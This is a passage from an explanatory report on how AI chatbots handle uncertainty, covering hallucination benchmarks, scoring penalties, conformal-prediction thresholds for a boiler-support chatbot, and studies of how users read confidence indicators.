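| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Fable scores 67 points, Carbon 54 and Argon 46. If it cancels out three, the models score about the same. If it cancels out five, Argon scores about 38 points, slightly ahead of Carbon, and Fable falls to 19. Under the rule from Kalai and colleagues, a model facing a penalty of five should answer only when its chance of being right is above 83%.

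The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, also affects the rate. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. LFM3-1.7B had the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. It is tiny by current standards and presumably knows few of the answers, so a low rate may only mean that a model declines most questions.

The hallucination rate can also penalise a model for learning. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an overall index, which gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions earns 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it then learns one more fact and answers correctly where it had abstained, it has 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 abstentions, and its score falls to 8 + 2 = 10 points.

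Net scores have improved a lot. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark first appeared, and the best scored 13. Fable scored 67 on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that most models could already answer. For OpenAI's models, more knowledge seems to explain most of the progress. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, fell from 60% to 54% on the older questions. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 55% on the new ones.

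None of these figures takes the model's stated confidence into account. For specialised "decision models", which mostly choose between given options, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a score that does. A right answer earns between 50 and 100 points and a wrong one between 0 and 50, with the model's confidence determining the exact score within each range. Whether this rewards honest reporting of confidence depends on how the score changes as confidence rises. A linear change would encourage overstatement, as does a penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome.

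### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines that call for honesty about uncertainty. In 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It wanted its models to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to use ordinary words rather than percentages unless the user asked for a number or the subject was technical. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something relevant, and to convey no more or less confidence than it has.

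A ranking of outcomes like OpenAI's isn't enough to determine when a model should answer, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that no answer scores 0 and a hedged right answer scores 1. OpenAI's ranking allows a hedged wrong answer to score either −1 or −9. At −1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, but at −9 it should answer only above 90%.

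The guidelines are also hard to compare with the AA-Omniscience results. The answer "I'm not certain, but I think it's 1.5 bar" follows the guidelines, but the benchmark presumably counts it as wrong if the correct pressure is 1.2 bar. A high hallucination rate therefore shows that a model often guesses, but not that it fails to express uncertainty when it does.

### Choosing a threshold from past answers

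A company that runs a chatbot can set the threshold itself. Suppose a boiler manufacturer has 499 past answers from its support chatbot. Each has a confidence score, and the manufacturer's engineers have marked each one right or wrong. The manufacturer wants at most 5% of questions to end with the user receiving a wrong answer. It can use a method from a family called conformal prediction:

1. List the scores of the wrong answers, from highest to lowest.
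2. Count the past cases plus the next one, which makes 500, and take 5% of that, which is 25.
3. Use the 25th score on the list as the threshold. If the list has fewer than 25 scores, release every answer.
4. Release a new answer only if its score is above the threshold. Otherwise, the chatbot says it doesn't know or passes the question to an engineer.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The next user receives a wrong answer only if the chatbot's answer is wrong and scores higher than the 25th wrong answer on the list. The new answer would then be one of the 25 highest-scoring wrong answers among all 500 cases. The chance of this is at most 25/500, or 5%, if the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, so that any of the 500 was equally likely to come last. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability.

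The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but a chatbot with a useless score has to withhold far more answers. If 40% of its answers are wrong and the score is unrelated to correctness, the chatbot can show only about one answer in eight.

The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers that users see. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. If the manufacturer's chatbot answers half of the questions and 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, 10% of its answers are wrong.

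The manufacturer can limit errors among the released answers by fixing a threshold and then having engineers check a fresh batch of answers that passed it. Suppose they check 100 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3%. If it tries many thresholds on the same batch and keeps the best, it needs a stricter calculation, because some thresholds will look good by luck.

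### When the questions change

Both guarantees are averages over the questions that users happened to ask. Suppose 90% of questions are about common boilers, where 1% end in a wrong answer, and 10% are about rare makes, where 41% do. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, which meets the guarantee but gives owners of rare boilers little protection. If half of the questions during a cold week are about rare makes, the overall rate rises to 21%, because the threshold was chosen on a sample with far fewer such questions. A new version of the model can also break the guarantee, because the same score may correspond to a different error rate.

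Terven and colleagues tested how well a fitted threshold carries over, though their method had no formal guarantee. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, then calculated its P(True) for each answer. Using 500 labelled TriviaQA answers, they fitted a curve to convert this score into a probability of being right. They released only answers whose estimated probability was above 65% or, in a second test, 85%. They also trained a separate copy of the model, called a selector, on 8,000 labelled answers.

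Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector released answers to more of the new TriviaQA questions than P(True) did (30.9% compared with 20.2%) and had a lower error rate (14.5% compared with 23.0%). But on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the same selector and curve scored worse than always abstaining, so at one or both thresholds the released answers must have been right less often than the threshold required. Moon had found a similar failure when moving from TriviaQA to PopQA.

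Some of the shortfall may come from the marking, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. Even so, an operator should not assume that a threshold set on one kind of question will work for another. The operator has to keep paying someone to label a random sample of recent answers, and has to recalculate the threshold when the results drift.

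### How people read a confidence indicator

An operator could show users how confident the model is instead of withholding doubtful answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to seeing a model's confidence. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees were 16 to 29 years old. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how much of it came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

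These interpretations of a confidence score can lead users to different decisions about the same boiler. If a chatbot gives a six-step procedure and states 85% confidence, one user may expect the whole procedure to work about six times in seven. Another may expect about five of the six steps to be right, in which case the procedure could still fail because the remaining step names the wrong valve.

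In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday matters such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways people checked its answers. They more often looked online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

In the experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each person a screenshot of one chat about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of five indicators or none. Four indicators expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or the wording of the answer, and the fifth showed only sources. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

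On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The same groups rated right answers at 3.77 on average and wrong ones at 3.62, so the arbitrary indicator changed ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small. Some of the errors were serious, such as a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol instead of 100 mg. People were more sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

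People initially trusted percentages the least and simple labels the most, although most of those interviewed had preferred percentages. The lower trust may not be a problem, since "85%" implies a 15% chance of error that "high confidence" leaves unstated.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked for new ratings. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. Indicators may still matter in ordinary use, because a confidence label adds nothing once people know an answer is wrong, but users are rarely told. A single screenshot also can't show whether people learn over several months that a particular chatbot's "high confidence" is reliable.

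Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation, and that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But trust may simply have fallen from a higher starting point to about the same level, because people had initially perceived high-confidence answers as more accurate by about as much as the difference between the two falls. Deliberately lowering the confidence number would also make it miscalibrated. A cautious operator can instead leave the number unaltered and add a warning to check any answer with confidence below, say, 90%.

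### What makes this hard in a real product

The difficulty depends partly on who runs the chatbot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can read their own models' token probabilities and internal activity. A company that builds a support chatbot on someone else's model often gets only the text, so it can't use probes or the scores that take the least computation. A selector like the one Terven and colleagues trained might still work, because it takes only the question and the proposed answer as input. They tested it on answers from the model it was fine-tuned from, so it is unclear how well it would judge a different model's answers.

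Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output, but it is expensive with the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, a speed of 103 tokens per second and a wait of about 232 seconds before the answer begins. If the model spends that wait reasoning at its usual speed, it produces about 24,000 tokens, which cost about $0.96. Ten extra samples would add about $9.60 to each question. That is far less than the cost of repairing a flooded kitchen, but few companies would pay it for every question about a recipe.

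An operator can reduce the cost of sampling by using a lower effort setting or a cheaper model, such as GPT-6.2 Sol at $10 per million output tokens. Del and colleagues' results also suggest that one extra sample, combined with stated confidence, gives much of the benefit. Running the samples in parallel avoids most of the extra waiting. Price therefore limits how widely an operator can use sampling, but doesn't rule it out where errors are serious.

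Long answers are a harder problem, because small chances of error add up. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole answer to reach 90%, each claim would have to be about 99% likely to be right. An operator that applies a 90% threshold to whole answers would withhold nearly all long answers, including those whose only error is an unimportant date.

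Scoring each claim separately would be more useful. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed proposed this, with the chatbot highlighting the parts the user should check. The researchers cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more of the right ones. The operator would also need outcome labels for individual claims, which are scarcer than labels for whole answers.

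Most operators never find out whether their chatbot's answers worked. In the survey, the most common way to check an answer was to look online, and the operator doesn't see what the user finds. The reports that do arrive are a biased sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers about boilers are wrong, half of the users with a wrong answer write in, and one in ten of the others do. The company receives 50 complaints and 90 thanks, and would estimate an error rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%. If annoyed users leave without complaining, the reports understate the error rate instead. A conformal threshold based on such reports therefore has no guarantee. The company could instead pick past answers at random and pay engineers to check them, which is feasible for 500 questions about its own boilers but much harder for a general chatbot.

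Users may also prefer answers that sound sure. Warren and colleagues found that high-confidence indicators generally produced better first impressions, even when the answer was wrong. However, the people interviewed said they would accept a low-confidence error, and one said of a high-confidence error, "I'll be very mad." Users can only react this way to errors they notice, and only 14 of the 1,000 people surveyed said they always verify a chatbot's answers. A company that relies on ratings given straight after each reply would see the better first impressions but miss much of the later dissatisfaction with confident errors.
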